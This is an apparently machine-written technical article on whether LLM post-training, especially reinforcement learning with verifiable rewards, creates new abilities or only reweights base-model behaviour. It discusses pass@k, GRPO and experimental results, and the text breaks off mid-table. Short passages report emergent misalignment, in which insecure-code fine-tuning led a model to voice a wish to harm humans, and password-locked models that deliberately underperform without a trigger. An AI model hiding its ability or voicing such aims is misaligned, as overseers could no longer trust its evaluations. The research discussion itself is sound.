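# Post-training gains that selection among base-model behaviours cannot explain

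## The selection account and how a model's reach is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and it turns the base model into the assistants and problem solvers that people use.

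Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting competence comes from post-training. On one account, none of it does, because the base model could already do all these things, though rarely and unreliably, and post-training makes it do them often. The dispute matters more now that post-training is no longer a light finishing step. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), reinforcement learning, one kind of post-training, now takes more compute on balance than pretraining.

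### What post-training does to a base model

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give each token of those responses a higher probability. Distillation is similar, except that a stronger model, the teacher, supplies either the responses or its own token probabilities for the student model to match. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts, known as rollouts, and an automatic check scores each one, for instance by running unit tests or comparing the final answer with a known one. Training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so.

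*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced what is now a common RLVR algorithm, puts these methods into a single formula. Every update is an average of terms of the form

coefficient × ∇ log π(response | prompt),

where π is the probability the model gives to the response and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise it. In SFT the responses come from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1. Rejection fine-tuning samples responses from the model that SFT produced, keeps the correct ones and trains on those. In reinforcement learning the responses come from the model as it stands at that moment, and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be negative.

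The source of the training responses is the deciding factor in the dispute about ability. A dataset or a teacher can supply text that the model would almost never have written, while in RLVR the model learns only from its own rollouts.

### The selection account

Call a distinct way of responding a mode: a persona, a style, a strategy for solving a problem. A model's distribution over responses y to a prompt x is then a mixture,

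P(y | x) = w₁P₁(y | x) + w₂P₂(y | x) + …,

in which each P is one mode and each w is the share of the time that the model uses it. The selection account is the claim that post-training changes the w's and leaves the P's alone. That can go a long way. Suppose a model uses a careful mode 2% of the time and solves 80% of problems in it, and otherwise uses a sloppy mode that solves 5%. Its overall success rate is 6.5%. Training that picked the careful mode every time would raise this to 80%, about twelvefold, without either mode getting better at anything. It would also stop at 80%.

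People have defended this idea in several forms, which differ in what they take the modes to be. In the persona form, the modes are characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a statement from the AI company Anthropic, starts from the observation that predicting human text requires modelling the humans in it. To continue a forum thread well, a network needs some representation of who is posting and what they want. The formal version uses the language of Bayesian inference. Pretraining gives the network a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about the "Assistant" who answers in a chat transcript, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example, a prompt x with a response y, then counts as evidence. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer x with y gain weight, and the others lose it.

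Anthropic's version, the persona selection model, is weaker than the selection account as defined above because it explicitly allows for new capabilities. For example, no persona in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the model must learn it in post-training. Anthropic describes this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. That description keeps the persona picture intact, but it means that a mode can acquire a skill.

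An older form of the selection account is the superficial alignment hypothesis, now mostly of historical interest. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (their word for post-training) teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 curated prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning, and asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of leading products on 300 test prompts. The workers judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58% and OpenAI DaVinci003's in 65%. This was a striking result for so little data, but a preference test on everyday requests is close to the most favourable test for a claim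 about format.

The hypothesis held up less well on harder tasks. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found that performance in mathematics, coding and multi-step question answering kept rising as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples, and they called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that adding only superficial knowledge to a base model was enough for safety and detoxification, but that the resulting model still did worse than the fully post-trained model on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering.

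Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined "knowledge" and "capabilities". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces both with the length in bits of the shortest program that, given a model's weights, reaches a target score on a task. If that program is very short, the model already had most of what the task needs. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes brought current open models to strong performance on some tasks. But when the researchers compared checkpoints, pretrained models typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best performance, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. Specifying one mode out of a large repertoire should take few bits, so programs of gigabytes fit poorly with the idea that post-training only selects. The true shortest program is uncomputable,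 however, so these lengths are upper bounds, and someone may yet find shorter programs.

In the reinforcement-learning debate, the selection account treats the modes as strategies for solving a problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reasoning paths an RLVR-trained model uses are already in the starting model's distribution, and that training makes the rewarded ones more frequent. Their main evidence is that the starting model overtakes the trained one when both get enough attempts per problem. Their claim covers current RLVR but not all post-training, since they think distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

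The selection account is strongest in explaining how the effects of narrow training spread. Researchers who fine-tuned a model to insert vulnerabilities into code found that it also began to express a wish to harm humans, and a model trained to use archaic bird names also claimed that the United States has 38 states. As Marks and colleagues point out, both results make sense if training shifts weight towards a kind of character who would write such things. The account also explains why the broad misbehaviour does not appear if the prompt asks for insecure code, since the same training examples then no longer suggest malice. It fits evidence from inside the networks too. Internal features that researchers extract from a pretrained model usually still work after post-training, and a direction in the network's activations that tracks "being the Assistant" exists before post-training begins.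 One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the persona selection model objected that its defenders could have told an equally plausible story if the insecure-code result had come out the other way, and asked for predictions made in advance. An author replied that the training code looked too egregious for that, and that a null result would not have counted as support. Even if the author is right, these successes mostly concern character and manner, and are much weaker evidence about whether a model can come to solve problems it could not solve before.

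### Measuring reach with pass@k

To test the strategy form, one has to know what the starting model can do at all, as opposed to what it usually does. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p, so it has to come from samples. The obvious method is to draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and put c/n in place of p, but this comes out too low on average for any k above 1. The usual estimator, which Yue and colleagues take from a 2021 paper on code generation by Chen and colleagues, avoids the bias:

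pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all size-k subsets of the samples that contain no correct attempt. Each such subset is itself a fair draw of k attempts, so averaging over all of them gives the right answer in expectation.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and gets 2 right. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three attempts, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Using c/n = 0.2 as the success rate would have given 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49.

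Averaged over a benchmark, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts scores close to zero on it at pass@1 but close to one at pass@1024. Researchers therefore use pass@k at large k to measure a model's reach, meaning the set of problems for which it can sample a correct response in a practical number of attempts. Finding a success of probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so each tenfold increase in k brings in successes about ten times rarer.

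If k, the number of attempts, is large enough, even a program that picks tokens uniformly at random will produce a correct proof, so "reach" is meaningful only relative to a stated budget. A more practical problem is that a model can guess the right answer. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guesser given 1,024 attempts would hit the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the written-out reasoning by hand to check whether correct answers came from correct arguments. Guessing is less of a problem for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

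### One GRPO update, and when it teaches nothing

Pass@k is also relevant to which behaviours reinforcement learning can reinforce. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, shows why in the case of a single mathematics problem with a binary reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

1. The model writes a group of rollouts for the problem, say eight.
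2. The checker scores them. Suppose two are correct, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43.
3. Each rollout gets an advantage, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation. Here the correct rollouts get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58.
4. The parameters move along the sum of advantage × ∇ log π over the rollouts, which makes every token of the correct attempts more probable and every token of the wrong ones less so. The algorithm clips the size of the change, and the original version adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

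If all eight fail, every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every reward minus the mean is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Each ∇ log π therefore gets a coefficient of 0, and the reward contributes nothing to the update, even if one of the eight was right until a slip in the last line. Only the drift penalty remains, and it contains no information about the problem. The reward also contributes nothing when all eight succeed, because every reward again equals the mean. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the general result that the size of the gradient scales with the spread of rewards in the group, so GRPO learns only from prompts that the model solves sometimes but not always.

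A group of K independent rollouts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^K. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculate in *I-SDPO* that about 18.5% of groups of 16 contain no successes at p = 0.1, and 2.8% at p = 0.2. At p = 0.001 the same formula gives 98.4%, so nearly all rollouts on that problem would be wasted. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls near-zero success the dead zone, and notes that at exactly zero no amount of sampling helps. Near-zero success is not rare, since ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems in that study within 16 attempts.

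This gives the strategy form a fairly compelling mechanism, since RLVR cannot reward what the model never samples. It does not prove that RLVR has a ceiling, though, because it concerns one prompt at one step. All prompts share the same parameters, so practice on easier problems might raise the success rate on a hard one from p = 0.0001 to p = 0.05. More than half of all groups of 16 would then contain a success, and the gradient would return. A process reward, which scores intermediate steps as well as the final answer, can also give different scores to different failed attempts. Developers can bring in outside help too. When a whole group fails, Zhang and colleagues use a copy of the model that has seen the correct solution to supply token-by-token targets.

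### Which model is the "base"?

Many papers use "base model" for whatever model their training run began with. That model is more accurately called the reference model, and it has often already been through post-training. Yue and colleagues started from true pretrained models in mathematics, but their coding comparisons began from an instruction-tuned model and from one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning system. They chose these because reinforcement learning from a raw base model has proved unstable in open coding projects. But they also credit distillation with extending a model's reach. A comparison that starts from a distilled model measures what the last stage of training added, but not what the earlier stages did.

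It has since become harder to say what counts as a base model. In December 2026, Lambert described a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which developers mix worked reasoning traces into high-quality web text. Lambert thinks it is unclear whether a true base model with minimal chain-of-thought ability (writing out intermediate reasoning) still exists, in public or inside the labs. If none does, "the base model could already do it" may be true of a current model only because developers taught it to reason before the experiment began.

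## When the selection account can be proved wrong

On its loosest reading, "the base model could already do it" means only that the model gives a correct output some nonzero probability. This is true of every base model and every task, so no experiment could count against it. The softmax function computes the probability of each possible next token by exponentiating its raw score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Exponentials are never zero, so every token has some probability at every step. The probability of a finite string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite string has some probability too, including correct proofs of theorems that nobody has proved yet.

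Write q for the base model's distribution over responses and π for the distribution after any amount of post-training. Since q is never zero, the ratio ω = π/q is always a finite number, and

π(y | x) = ω(y | x) · q(y | x).

A softmax gives every possible output some probability, so post-training "only reweights" the base model's outputs, whatever happened in training. The same would be true if the developers replaced the base model with a better one from another company that used the same vocabulary. It would also be true of pretraining, since a network with random parameters ends in a softmax too. On this reading, pretraining taught the network nothing, which presumably no defender of the selection account would accept.

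The word "selection" can also have a technical meaning that makes it true automatically. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that one training step obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs].

Here s is the trait score of a prompt and response, ω compares the model just after the step with the model just before it, and Δs is any change in the score of the same prompt and response. The covariance is the selection term, and the remainder is the transmission term. If the trait can be judged from the text alone, transmission is zero, because a sycophantic response stays sycophantic whichever checkpoint produced it. Correctness is such a trait, so if correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, any gain in accuracy counts entirely as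 selection by construction.

This is not an objection to using the equation to predict side effects, which is its intended use. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and their estimates closely matched the measured change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. But each ω is relative to the previous checkpoint rather than the base model, and a long series of small selections can end up far from where it began, as it did when natural selection produced eyes.

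### The KL-regularised optimum

A more mathematical argument for the selection account starts from the objective that many reinforcement-learning methods use, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/q) over responses drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is

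π*(y | x) = q(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), or π* ∝ q · exp(r/β),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*.

The form of the equation cannot exclude any result, even though the optimum, the base model q times a weight, resembles the selection account. Any trained model π is the exact optimum for the reward r = β log(π/q). *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) applies this to supervised fine-tuning by deriving the "energy" (a negative reward) that would make the distribution of the demonstrations the optimum. Such an energy always exists as long as the base model gives the demonstrations some probability.

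The selection account does make predictions if the reward is fixed in advance. Suppose r is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The probability of every correct response to a given problem then grows by the same factor, so a method that made up 5% of the correct responses before training still makes up 5% of them afterwards. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also prove, in *The Invisible Leash*, that ideal reweighting of this kind can never lower expected pass@k, at any k. The best-known empirical argument for selection conflicts with this result, because Yue and colleagues found that the starting model overtakes the trained one at large k. If that pattern is real, RLVR in practice departs from the formula, perhaps because each update relies on a handful of rollouts and reinforces whichever correct method happened to appear in them.

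### Exact support and the theorem about it

*The Invisible Leash* also contains a theorem that people often cite as showing a hard limit. A model's exact support is the set of outputs to which it gives nonzero probability. Wu and colleagues state that RLVR with on-policy updates (updates from the model's own current samples) can never add a correct response to this set. If q(y | x) = 0, the model never samples y, so the checker never rewards y and no update raises its probability.

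For a softmax model, the condition q(y | x) = 0 never holds. The exact support of both the base model and the trained model is every finite string, so the theorem is consistent with a gain of any size. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the nominal support spans the entire output space.

Probabilities of exactly zero do occur when developers truncate the sampling. With top-p sampling at 0.95, a common setting, the program draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. But the proof does not apply here because responses share parameters, so an update on one response can lift a token in another response above the cut-off even though the program never sampled it.

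Wu and colleagues offer a softer theorem for responses that are rare but possible. It limits the probability of such a response after an update to at most

γ + (1 − γ) · e^b · (τ + √(2δ)),

where γ is the share of deliberate exploration, b the strength of the reward weighting, τ a small threshold and δ the KL divergence that the policy has already built up from the base. The trouble is the square root. Once δ reaches 0.5, this limit is at least 1, and every probability satisfies it. Half a unit is very little. By the same paper's calculation, concentrating entirely on the correct responses to a problem that the base model solves 10% of the time costs a divergence of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. So the bound has force only near the start of training, before the model has improved much on the problem in question.

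### Empirical support

Empirical support, which counts only what a model produces often enough to observe, is the testable replacement for exact support. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) illustrates the difference with a problem whose solution contains the m-bit output of a random function. A model with access to the function looks the output up, while a model without access has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2^−m. Both models have the right answer in their exact support, but if m is 256, the model without access will in practice never produce it, so the answer is outside that model's empirical support.

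The set must be defined carefully, however. Wu and colleagues first define empirical support as the correct responses whose individual probability exceeds a threshold ε, such as 1 in 10,000. That definition would leave almost nothing in the set for a model that writes long reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in their study wrote about 10,400 tokens per response, with an average entropy of 0.44 per token, which implies a probability of roughly 10^−2000 for a typical response. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all correct responses to a problem. Their experiments therefore count problems, and a problem is in a model's empirical support if at least one of a stated number of samples passes the check. Counting problems does not detect new methods for problems that were already solved.

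Whether training appears to have expanded what a model can solve can depend on the number of samples. On a set of dice-probability puzzles, the base model solved none with one attempt each, 6% with 16 attempts, 54% with 2,048 and all of them with 8,192. A version trained with RLVR solved 18% with one attempt and all of them with 32. A comparison that stopped at 16 samples would have shown a large expansion that disappeared by 8,192.

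A run of failures cannot prove that the probability of success is zero, but it does set an upper limit on it. After n straight failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. It comes from setting the chance of n straight failures, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p. For 8,192 failures, the limit is about 0.037%, or one success in 2,700 attempts.

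### Thirty steps in a row

Small changes in a model can look very large from this vantage point. Take a task that needs 30 correct steps in a row, and a base model that gets each step right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability

0.3^30 ≈ 2 × 10^−16,

about 2 times in 10^16. At a million attempts a second, one would wait some 150 years for the first success. Now let training raise the probability of each step to 0.98. The model completes the task with probability 0.98^30 ≈ 0.55.

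Whether training selected something that was already there depends on whether we judge by tokens or by whole responses. The right step was already a common choice for the base model, and training made it about three times as common. But more than half the time, the trained model now produces a whole response of a kind that nobody could have sampled from the base model in a lifetime.

Whether selection among modes can explain the gain depends on how long a mode lasts. If the model picks a mode at the start of a response and keeps it, a careful mode that gets 98% of steps right would finish the task 55% of the time. Its weight in the base model could then have been at most 4 × 10^−16, and it would be odd to call such a mode part of the model's repertoire. But if the model can pick again at every step, a careful mode with a weight of about 0.3 explains the base model's performance, and a weight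 close to 1 explains the trained model's. Personas are supposed to persist, so only the strategy form of the account can use this explanation. Step-by-step selection is a reasonable description of the mechanism, but it no longer implies that sampling the base model will reveal what training can reach.

The example also separates what the objective allows from what the algorithm can reach. With a reward of 1 for finishing the task, the optimum q · exp(r/β) gives 55% success when β is about 0.028, so the penalty would not keep the model from that rate. The model would still not get there, because a training run on this task alone would never produce a success. If the training mix also included three-step versions of the task, which the base model finishes 2.7% of the time, a little over a third of groups of 16 rollouts on those versions would contain a success to learn from.

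### A form that can fail

A version of the selection account that an experiment could refute has to fix the modes. In the mixture that defines the account, let s_m be the probability that mode m, with weight w_m, solves a given problem. The base model's overall success rate is

s_base = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … .

No term in the sum is negative, so each one is at most the total, and therefore

s_m ≤ s_base / w_m.

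If training changes only the weights on the modes, the new success rate is a weighted average of the same s_m's, so it cannot exceed the success rate of the best mode. The base model's failures limit how high that rate can be.

The bound is loose when the base model does fairly well. In the earlier example, where the careful mode has weight 2% and the overall success rate is 6.5%, the upper bound on the careful mode's success rate is 325%, which rules nothing out. The bound becomes useful on problems that the base model almost never solves.

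Say a researcher draws 128 samples on each of 100 problems and gets no successes at all. Taken one at a time, the problems tell us little, since 3/128 is 2.3%. Pooling all 12,800 samples gives a limit of 3/12,800, or 0.023%, on the average success rate over the set. The problems need not be equally hard for this. The probability of failing throughout is at most exp(−12,800 × average success rate), however the successes are distributed among them. Dividing by the weight of a mode gives the highest average success rate it could have:

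| Weight of the mode in the base model | Highest possible success rate of the mode |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23% |
| 1% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.05% | 47% |
| below 0.023% | no limit |

If the trained model then solves half of the problems, some mode must be able to solve at least half of them, and the base model used that mode in at most 0.047% of its responses, or about one in 2,100. That result would refute any account in which post-training selects a mode that the base model used 1% of the time.

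A defender of the selection account can still propose a rarer mode. Whether that is plausible depends on the size of the training run, because reinforcement learning has to sample a mode before it can reward it. At its initial rate, a run of 100,000 rollouts would draw a mode of weight 0.047% about 47 times, which may well be enough for reinforcement to begin. If a hundred times as many base-model samples still produced no success, the expected number would fall below one. Anyone who wants to rule out selection should therefore sample the starting model at least as heavily as the training run did, and preferably more, though few evaluation budgets are set with this in mind.

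The calculation needs some assumptions:

- The samples are independent. Reusing a cached response or the same random seed would break this.
- The base model uses each mode equally often on every problem, and so does the trained model. If a strategy appears only on the kind of problem where it works, or if training learns to send each problem to a different specialist mode, the pooled bound does not apply. This is a natural assumption for personas and a rather doubtful one for strategies.
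- The researcher did not choose the 100 problems because those same samples had failed.

A test needs one batch of samples to pick the unsolved problems and a fresh batch to measure the model's success rate on them. If a model solves each of 1,000 problems 0.5% of the time, about 53% of them will show no success in 128 samples. Anyone who labels those problems "unsolved" and reuses the same samples will estimate the model's success rate on them at below 0.006%, when it is actually 0.5%.

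Errors in the checker have the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues point out that even a low rate of wrongly accepted answers can, at large sampling budgets, place a problem in a model's empirical support when the model cannot solve it. A few such acceptances would make the base model look more capable than it is and wrongly protect the selection account from refutation.

### Skills that sampling does not find

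A network may also have learned a skill even when sampling finds zero successes. Researchers can train a model to answer competently when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it does not. Without the password, the model shows near-zero coverage on hard problems, however many samples one draws. Yet fine-tuning on a few demonstrations, far too few to teach the skill from scratch, restores it.

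Password-locked models are consistent with the mixture bound. They contain a mode with a very high success rate and almost no weight on ordinary prompts, which the bound allows. They show that modes this rare can exist in practice. It is much less clear how often such modes arise unintentionally, since pretraining has no step that trains a model to perform below its ability. A more ordinary concern is that a base model has the skill but misinterprets the task in the prompt.

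So before calling a gain new, a researcher should try to draw the skill out of the starting model by cheaper means:

- Prompting. The prompt should describe the task and the answer format, and the checker should accept equivalent answers. When Wu and colleagues tested a starting model on a collection of reasoning puzzles, it wrote palindromes with spaces between the letters and prime factorisations with exponents, both of which the original checker would have marked wrong. They changed the instructions and the answer processing before comparing the models.
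- Few-shot examples, meaning solved problems placed in the prompt ahead of the real one. To a model that continues documents, a page of worked solutions is a much better hint than a bare question that another solution should follow.
- Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the network's internal activations while it generates. This can push the model towards a mode that no prompt reliably triggers, and it leaves the parameters alone.
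- Fine-tuning on a small number of demonstrations, taken from problems outside the test set. A second run on demonstrations with the right format and useless content helps to show whether the model was missing the skill or only the format.

If prompting or few-shot examples elicit the skill from the base model, that is fairly strong evidence that the skill was already there, although even a prompt can carry information, and a worked example of the exact method needed would teach it. Fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Ten demonstrations probably elicit a skill the model already has and ten thousand may teach a new one, but nobody has a principled threshold between them. The program-length measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues at least suggests a unit for this, the number of bits needed to elicit the skill. If none of these methods works, the case for a new ability is much stronger, but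 still not conclusive, since someone may later find a better prompt.

### Elicitation, creation and "accessible support"

Li and Liu try to combine these considerations in one framework. They argue that SFT and reinforcement learning can each produce imitation or discovery, depending on where the training responces come from and how strong the KL penalty is, so it is a mistake to equate SFT with imitation and reinforcement learning with discovery. They propose asking whether training stays within a model's accessible support, which is the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with a finite budget. They call making behaviours in this set more reliable elicitation, and changing the set creation.

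They describe the base model's distribution as a landscape with four regimes. Basins contain behaviours the model already produces under ordinary sampling, such as following a format, and training stabilises them. Tails contain behaviours that are rare in single attempts but appear under repeated sampling. Behaviours behind barriers need a series of unlikely intermediate steps, as in long reasoning or many-step tool use, and reaching them takes something extra, such as search or rewards for partial progress. The fourth regime contains behaviours that have no support in the base model's distribution.

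The paper's account of tails usefully explains how reweighting alone can produce a sudden jump. Under the KL-regularised optimum, a rare response overtakes a common one when its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of how many times rarer it was. For a response a thousand times rarer with a reward advantage of 1, that happens when β drops below about 0.145. A benchmark score can rise sharply at that point even though the model has acquired nothing new. The paper also sensibly recommends that when reinforcement learning beats ordinary SFT, it be compared with SFT on the model's own checker-selected samples, since the advantage may come entirely from selection.

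The boundary between elicitation and creation is less satisfactory. The only sharp line in the mathematics is at a base probability of exactly zero, where the energy diverges. Softmax models never assign a probability of exactly zero, as Li and Liu observe, so the fourth regime, taken literally, is empty. The formula also contains no barriers. The 30-step task is a clear example of a barrier, but in the equation it is just another outcome with a small q, which a small enough β would make common.

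The selection account must therefore rely on accessible support, and whether that can be measured depends on which budgets its definition includes. The proposed budgets are sampling, decoding, search, optimisation and divergence. With only sampling and decoding, accessible support reduces to empirical support, which pass@k measures. Search can be added if the search procedure is specified. Optimisation is harder to handle. If a behaviour counts as accessible whenever a modest amount of training can reach it, then by definition a modest training run can never create a behaviour, and again no experiment can prove the account wrong. If the definition allows no training at all, it excludes password-locked skills, and ten demonstrations would count as creating a skill the model plainly already had.

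Li and Liu concede that the notion is "not meant to be a new formal object with a unique estimator" and call it diagnostic. I think this description is fair, but it means that two groups can disagree about whether the same result was creation without either making a mistake. They could settle the disagreement only by agreeing beforehand on the starting model, the decoding settings, the number of samples and how much fine-tuning still counts as drawing a skill out.

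## Evidence that reinforcement learning stays within the base model's reach

If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's existing successes more frequent, the trained model should solve more problems when each model gets one attempt per problem, and its lead should shrink as attempts are added. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In most of their comparisons, the base model overtook the trained one as attempts increased further.

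### Crossing pass@k curves

The mathematics experiments compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus LLaMA-3.1-8B, with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on grade-school and competition problems. Each model made up to 128 attempts per problem on the larger benchmarks and up to 1,024 on two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two stronger trained models also lost their lead on AIME 2024, although they began nearly 30 points ahead.

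The lists of solved problems are more informative than the curves. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is low when a model gives each token of a text a high probability on average. On two AIME problems, the base model assigned the trained model's responses perplexities in the lower part of the range for its own responses. This evidence is limited because it covers only two problems and because an average over many tokens can hide a few very improbable ones. Suppose a 1,000-token solution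 depends on three tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 each. Its perplexity is only 2% higher than if those tokens were certain, but the base model is a billion times less likely to write it.

An obvious reply is that the training runs were short. In their own experiments, Yue and colleagues trained a 7B base model on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 others:

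| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

More training made the loss of coverage worse. But at 128 prompts per step, 450 steps took the model through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, and between steps 150 and 450 accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on the test problems. That looks a lot like overfitting, so the table is weak evidence about a long run on varied problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training at scale would eventually let a model surpass its base.

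The crossing is also less consistent than the headline result suggests. In the same paper's comparison of six RLVR algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%), and three of the six scored higher on the Omni-MATH test problems.

Later results are just as mixed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results with 1,024 samples per problem for Qwen3-14B-Base and two trained versions of it. The base model scored higher than both on AIME 2024, with 90.0% against 83.3% and 86.7%, but lower on AIME 2025, with 76.7% against 83.3% and 90.0%. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 on AIME 2024 by 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and raised it by 13.3 for Qwen3-8B. When training used a curriculum (a planned progression of problems),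 Qwen2.5-7B gained 12.2 points instead.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that a base model reached 36.7% on AIME 2026 after 32 attempts, level with one trained version and ahead of two others at 30.0% and 26.7%. Base models may do better on older exams because they saw the answers in pretraining, but that is a less likely explanation for a result on such a recent exam. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the base model's leads here are only two and three problems.

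### Questions gained and lost

Many gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in a net difference in pass@k. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted questions into four groups: those both models solved, those only the trained model solved (gains), those only the starting model solved (losses), and those neither solved. They drew far more samples per question than Yue and colleagues: 4,096 or 8,192 for most of the mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other subjects.

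| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

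Losses outnumber gains in every row. The first row is the most relevant to the objection about short runs, because Wu and colleagues chose the ProRL models for their unusually long training. If the two 1.5B models were equally capable, the 223 questions that only one of them solved would split roughly in half. The actual split was 48 to 175, which is far too uneven to be due to chance.

However, the trained model had little left to discover on these benchmarks. The starting model, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions. Of the remaining 841, 332 came from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that practice at reasoning would not teach. The trained model solved 5.7% of the questions the starting model had missed and failed 6.8% of those it had solved, so most of the 3.6-to-1 ratio of losses to gains comes from the starting model's high score. The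 net loss is real, but the count is weak evidence that RLVR rarely discovers anything.

Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks, includes hard graph colouring puzzles, in which neighbouring nodes must get different colours. With one attempt per puzzle, the starting model solved 12% and the long-trained model solved 96%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved 100%. This is probably the best single example for the selection account, because the eightfold improvement in accuracy came entirely on puzzles that the starting model could already solve.

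On other tasks, training seems to have left the model unable to gain much from extra attempts. When counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 30% of the puzzles with either two or 1,024 attempts, while the starting model rose from 4% to 40%. On questions about family relationships, the starting model rose from 14% to 100% and the trained model from 84% to only 88%. These questions have few possible answers, though, so a model that varies its guesses will eventually get the right one.

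On three tasks the trained model, here the earlier ProRL-1.5B-v1, kept its lead up to the largest budget tested:

| Task | One attempt, start → trained | Largest budget, start → trained |
|---|---|---|
| arc_1d (infer a rule that transforms a row of digits) | 1% → 4% | 57% → 68% (2,048 attempts) |
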